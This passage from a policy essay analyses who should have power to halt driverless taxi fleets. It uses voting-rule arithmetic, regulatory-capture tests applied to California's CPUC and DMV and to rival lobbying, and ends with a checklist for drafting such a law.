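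Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should usually require more members to agree. With five authorities instead of three, letting any one of them halt a system is better than requiring two to agree only if missing a danger is at least about 24 times as bad as a needless halt. With 27 authorities, the number of EU member states, there would be a 75% chance that at least one would wrongly halt any given safe system. A single country's halt should therefore apply only in that country until somebody else has checked it.

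### Making a needless halt cheaper

A legislature can keep the any-one rule's high detection rate and shorten mistaken halts by making each authority's halt expire quickly unless a reviewer extends it.

If a needless halt normally lasts 40 days before the company gets it lifted, making it expire after ten days would cut its harm to about a quarter. If a perfect reviewer extended every justified halt and no others, the any-one rule would beat an ordinary two-of-three rule whenever a missed danger did more than about 0.9 times as much harm as a 40-day needless halt.

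Reviewers also make mistakes. If they extended 90% of justified halts and 10% of needless ones, the threshold would be about 1.8, still less than half of 4.2. This calculation counts every justified halt they didn't extend as a danger missed altogether.

As a rough example, suppose each lost Waymo ride costs a passenger $5 in money and inconvenience. At the 51,000 rides a day Waymo reached in California in September 2026, a needless 40-day halt would cost passengers about $10 million. If officials valued preventing a death at $13 million, the ordinary any-one rule would need to prevent harm equal to about three deaths each time it caught a danger that the two-of-three rule missed to be the better choice. With the ten-day limit and imperfect reviewers, one or two would be enough. Including the company's losses and any crashes by the human drivers who replaced its cars would raise these figures.

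The benefit would disappear if the reviewers extended fewer than about 69% of justified halts, because the any-one rule would then catch fewer dangers than the two-of-three rule. The company would then need to influence only the reviewers, however many independent authorities had ordered a stop.

Review can also change how the first authority behaves. In the case Sah and Stiglitz worked out, people demanded stronger evidence when their approval was final than when they knew a superior would check it. A fire chief whose order lasts ten days might similarly act on evidence that would not convince the head of a state agency. This is partly the purpose of a short stop, but it also means halting more safe systems. If each authority caught 70% of dangers but wrongly halted 10% of safe systems, then under the any-one rule they would together catch 97% of dangers and halt 27% of safe systems, almost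 twice as many as before.

### When authorities rely on the same evidence

Authorities often get their information from the same company, which weakens the assumption made so far that their mistakes are independent. In October 2023, Cruise's accounts to several agencies left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Before the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, foreign regulators generally relied on the American one.

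If all three authorities always reached the same conclusion, having three would be no better than having one, and every rule would catch 60% of dangers and stop 5% of safe systems. If they shared a conclusion half the time and decided independently otherwise, the any-one rule would catch 77% of dangers instead of 94%, and the two-of-three rule would catch 62%. The threshold would still be 4.2, because both rules give the same result when the authorities share a conclusion, but the choice between the rules would matter only half as much.

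A company that hides evidence makes the authorities miss the same dangers without making them raise the same false alarms. If the authorities shared their misses half the time but still made needless halts independently, the any-one rule would gain only half as many extra detections for the same number of extra needless halts. The threshold would then double to about 8.5.

Giving each authority its own source of evidence can therefore be more useful than adding another authority. A city has video from its buses and fire engines, a state can demand driving logs, and a federal agency can compare incidents across the country. If all three wait for the company's summary, they are effectively one authority. Sah (1991) makes a related point about engineering, that unreliable parts can in theory form a completely reliable system, but only if there are infinitely many of them.

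When authorities share the power to halt a system, each can also end up waiting for another to act. If this made each of the three authorities half as likely to halt a dangerous system, the any-one rule would catch only 66% of dangers, about the same as the two-of-three rule did when none of them waited. To prevent this, the law should name one authority that must decide by a deadline, while allowing the others to act first.

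### A test for capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He expected any industry with enough political power to use the state to keep out new competitors.

One of Stigler's examples was limits on trucks. By the early 1930s, every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if the truck served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 if it served only one. Protecting roads is a good reason to limit trucks' weight, but it does not explain that difference, because a truck does the same damage whether or not it competes with a train. Stigler also found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, so concern for the roads probably mattered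 as well.

Capture is easy to allege, because almost every regulation benefits somebody. The Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask for more evidence than Stigler did. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards an industry's interest, through the industry's deliberate action. Their standard of proof can be turned into three questions about a halt:

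1. What would the regulator have done if it had followed a reasonable account of the public interest?
2. Has it repeatedly departed from that, in favour of the same group?
3. Did the group deliberately try to bring this about, and could its efforts plausibly have caused a good part of the change?

The first question is hard to settle because companies and their critics disagree about what the public needs. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the laws Congress has passed. For a driverless permit, the equivalent is the safety test in the state's statute or rules. This does not help much if the industry wrote the law, but it at least gives both sides the same standard.

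Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under weak capture, an interest group makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. So if an agency halts dangerous fleets a little too slowly because it is friendly with the companies, it should keep its emergency power, but other authorities should also have a way to act.

#### Have companies captured California's regulators?

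The CPUC let Cruise and Waymo expand in August 2023. Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted for both companies, had been Cruise's managing counsel from 2019 until he joined the commission (CPUC, 2023). Before going to Cruise, he had worked for the commission as a lawyer and adviser. The vote was 3–1, so his vote was decisive only if the five-member commission needed three votes to act.

That November, the Teamsters (2023) called on him to resign and said he had "almost certainly" known about Cruise's problems from the inside. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, said he should have recused himself, and reported that he had argued safety was a matter for the DMV, not the CPUC.

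Reynolds replied that he had stayed out of votes on autonomous vehicles for his first year and was now using his knowledge of the technology. Bob Stern, who co-wrote California's Political Reform Act, told Mission Local (2023) that Reynolds had acted legally because the ban on voting lasted only one year. Governor Newsom later made him president of the commission, effective 9 March 2026, according to the CPUC.

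The three questions help separate the conflict of interest from capture. The critics have a reasonable case on the first. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma, who cast the only vote against, wanted to wait until November so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. Her request was sensible, because San Francisco's transport agency had logged 600 incidents involving autonomous cars since June 2022.

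The evidence on the second question is weaker. A single vote doesn't establish a pattern, and the CPUC later collected the maximum available penalty from Cruise for withholding information. On the third, Cruise clearly campaigned in public for the expansion. Groups affiliated with the companies packed the hearing in matching yellow shirts, and two unions that spoke in favour had just signed labour agreements with Cruise. But no evidence has emerged that Cruise arranged Reynolds' appointment or his vote.

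The public record therefore shows a conflict of interest but does not prove capture. Even without proof, a legislature could bar commissioners from voting on matters involving a former employer for three years instead of one. The commission would sometimes lose a useful expert's vote, but the expert could still give advice in public.

California's DMV has faced suspicion as well. According to 404 Media, after someone requested records about Waymo's service in San Francisco, the DMV invited Waymo to sue it to block the release of crash and safety data. That looks far too friendly, but the agency may have wanted a judge to decide whether the data were trade secrets. Since then, the DMV has suspended Cruise's permits and taken Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways, which a captured agency would probably have tried to avoid.

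Lobbying records show how much companies spend trying to influence policy, but not whether they succeed. Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). In San Francisco, however, its spending fell from $129,659 in 2024 to $90,605 in 2025. Mission Local (2026) found that the 2025 total was less than one of the region's Teamsters organisations spent there.

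Waymo's experience in New York suggests that lobbying money does not always win. The company spent $1.1 million on lobbying there in the first half of 2026, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026). Early that year, however, the governor dropped a proposal to allow commercial robotaxi pilots outside New York City. Uber spent far more and got most of what it wanted, but its main goal was a change to car insurance law, so its success is little evidence of how lobbying affects driverless car policy.

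#### Do rivals capture halts?

Drivers' unions have an interest in halts because no human driver gets paid for a driverless ride. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* reports that the Teamsters helped defeat bills allowing driverless vehicles in six states in 2026. The union has also asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo indefinitely to protect communities and "working-class prosperity", according to MotorBiscuit.

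The unions can answer that they have never hidden this interest. In the Los Angeles Times (2026), the Teamsters said driverless trucks could be a safety hazard and could eliminate thousands of jobs. Both claims can be true, and people who drive for a living may notice dangers that an engineer would miss. Unions also don't all agree. An electricians' local whose members stood to gain work at charging depots supported the 2023 expansion, which the Teamsters opposed.

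Other rivals are companies. *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber has lobbied in Washington, DC and New Jersey for a rule that would make driverless cars share a platform with human drivers. The rule would suit Uber, which already runs such a platform. In the opinion piece *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) accuses lawyers of opposing safer cars because they earn money from crashes. That motive is plausible, but it answers only part of the third question.

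New York City comes closest to passing the test for capture by rivals. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's exclusion to opposition from the mayor, unions and the taxi lobby. These groups clearly tried to keep Waymo out, and their efforts plausibly made a difference. Showing that the result was against the public interest is harder. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers, keeping them out leads to more deaths. But elected politicians made the decision in public, and Carpenter and Moss note that some people regard repeated democratic decisions as the best available measure of the public interest. Waymo's service also never started in the city, and officials might find it harder to stop one that residents already use.

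The DMV's freeway restriction on Waymo does not look like capture by rivals. The Teamsters wanted the whole service suspended, but the DMV barred the cars only from freeways, where they had repeatedly entered work zones. Comparing the scope of a halt with the danger is a good practical check for capture, much like asking why a truck's weight limit depended on railroad stations. A regulator that responds to a freeway fault by also banning the cars from city streets should have to explain why.

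### Four ways to divide the power

A legislature can choose among four basic designs. The table pairs them with cases from the United States and abroad, with time measured from the event that prompted the halt.

| Design | Closest case | Days to halt | Who can prevent a justified halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permit agency | California's DMV: Cruise in 2023, Waymo's freeway driving in 2026 | 22 and 6 | The agency |
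| Any of several authorities, with a short stop and higher review | China's grounding of the 737 MAX; Italy's order on ChatGPT | 1 and 10 | The reviewer, once the stop expires |
| Joint consent | None. If China and the United States had both had to agree on the 737 MAX | 3 | Any authority whose consent is required |
| National decision with local consultation | Britain's pilots, with no known halt so far; on speed, the US grounding of the 737 MAX | 3 | The national authority |

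These numbers are not a fair comparison, because two crashes of nearly new airliners are much more alarming than a car in a closed lane. The DMV also acted much faster against Waymo, when some of the evidence was public, than against Cruise, so good evidence can matter as much as the design of the rules for halting.

**One permit agency** is the simplest arrangement. Everyone knows who is responsible, and the agency can build the expertise to judge a repair. But nobody else can step in if the agency is captured, understaffed or wrong. This problem is severe in Texas, because its only permit agency also lacks an emergency power.

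Letting **any of several authorities** halt a system could be the fastest design, but neither example in the table had all of its safeguards. No higher authority reviewed China's grounding, and Italy's order on ChatGPT had no automatic expiry date. The EU's newer procedure for AI systems adds a review, but a provisional ban can last six months before the Commission has to decide, which is too long for a stop based on one authority's judgement. A ten-day stop would need reviewers available at short notice.

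**Joint consent** protects companies well but gives everyone else little protection. No other EU country blocked ChatGPT, so Italy would have had to persuade one if its order had needed a second country to join. Joint consent makes more sense for lifting a halt than for ordering one, because authorities have had time to examine the evidence by the time they consider lifting it.

A law that requires authorities to agree should specify whether they must agree to let a system run or to halt it. Sah and Stiglitz showed that requiring everyone's approval is equivalent to giving each person a veto. Germany's two authorities must agree to let a driverless car run, so either can stop it. Requiring them to agree on a halt would instead let either one block it.

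**A national decision with local consultation** gives the whole country one answer and lets local officials contribute what they know. But consultation doesn't protect a city if the national agency fails to act. This design has the same main weakness as a single permit agency, on a larger scale.

For driverless taxis, combining the first two options is probably best. A state permit agency should remain responsible for long halts and restarts, because few cities can judge driving software. A few other authorities, such as a city's fire department and the state highway patrol, should each be able to order a ten-day stop after a defined incident. Their orders should cover only their own territory and the activity that caused the danger. For example, the fire department could keep the cars away from its stations but could not stop them statewide.

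The reviewers should be independent of both the permit agency and the industry. Otherwise, an agency that had been reluctant to halt a fleet could cancel the city's order. Texas already sends disputes over driverless permits to a separate hearings office, and California could do the same with disputes over short stops.

This combination would still produce more needless halts than California has now. Companies could reasonably object that even a ten-day halt can damage a small business, and passengers with few alternatives would also suffer. If reviewers overturned most of the halts in the first few years, the legislature should require two authorities to agree or demand stronger evidence before one could act.

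### A checklist for writing the law

1. **Trigger.** The law should list events that let an authority order a short stop, such as a death, a serious injury, or a second incident of the same kind within 30 days. Near misses should count too. A union or a competitor may report an incident, but the authority should verify it from video, logs or an official witness before ordering a stop.

2. **Deadline.** Within three days of learning of such an event, the permit agency should either order a halt or publish its reasons for not ordering one. This makes waiting for another authority a decision that somebody has to defend. If another authority orders a ten-day stop, the reviewers should hear the company and decide before the ten days end.

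3. **Default if the reviewers do not act.** The law should extend the stop once, for 20 days, and then let it lapse. If it lapsed immediately, reviewers could end every justified halt by ignoring it. If it never lapsed, an authority that favoured the company's rivals could keep a fleet off the road indefinitely. Together, the two periods match California's 30-day notice for an ordinary suspension, so the permit agency would have time to issue its own order. No authority should be able to order another short stop on the same evidence.

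4. **Published reasons.** Within a day, the authority should publish what happened, which cars and uses the order covers, and why a narrower order would not be enough. It should also list its recent meetings with the company, its competitors and unions. The authority could withhold trade secrets from the public but not from the reviewers. Other states and countries should receive the notice at the same time.

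5. **Restart test.** The order should state what the company must prove, including in situations it has not prepared for, and how many failures would be too many. If the agency later changes the test, it should publish the reason, so that neither the company nor its rivals can quietly negotiate a different standard.
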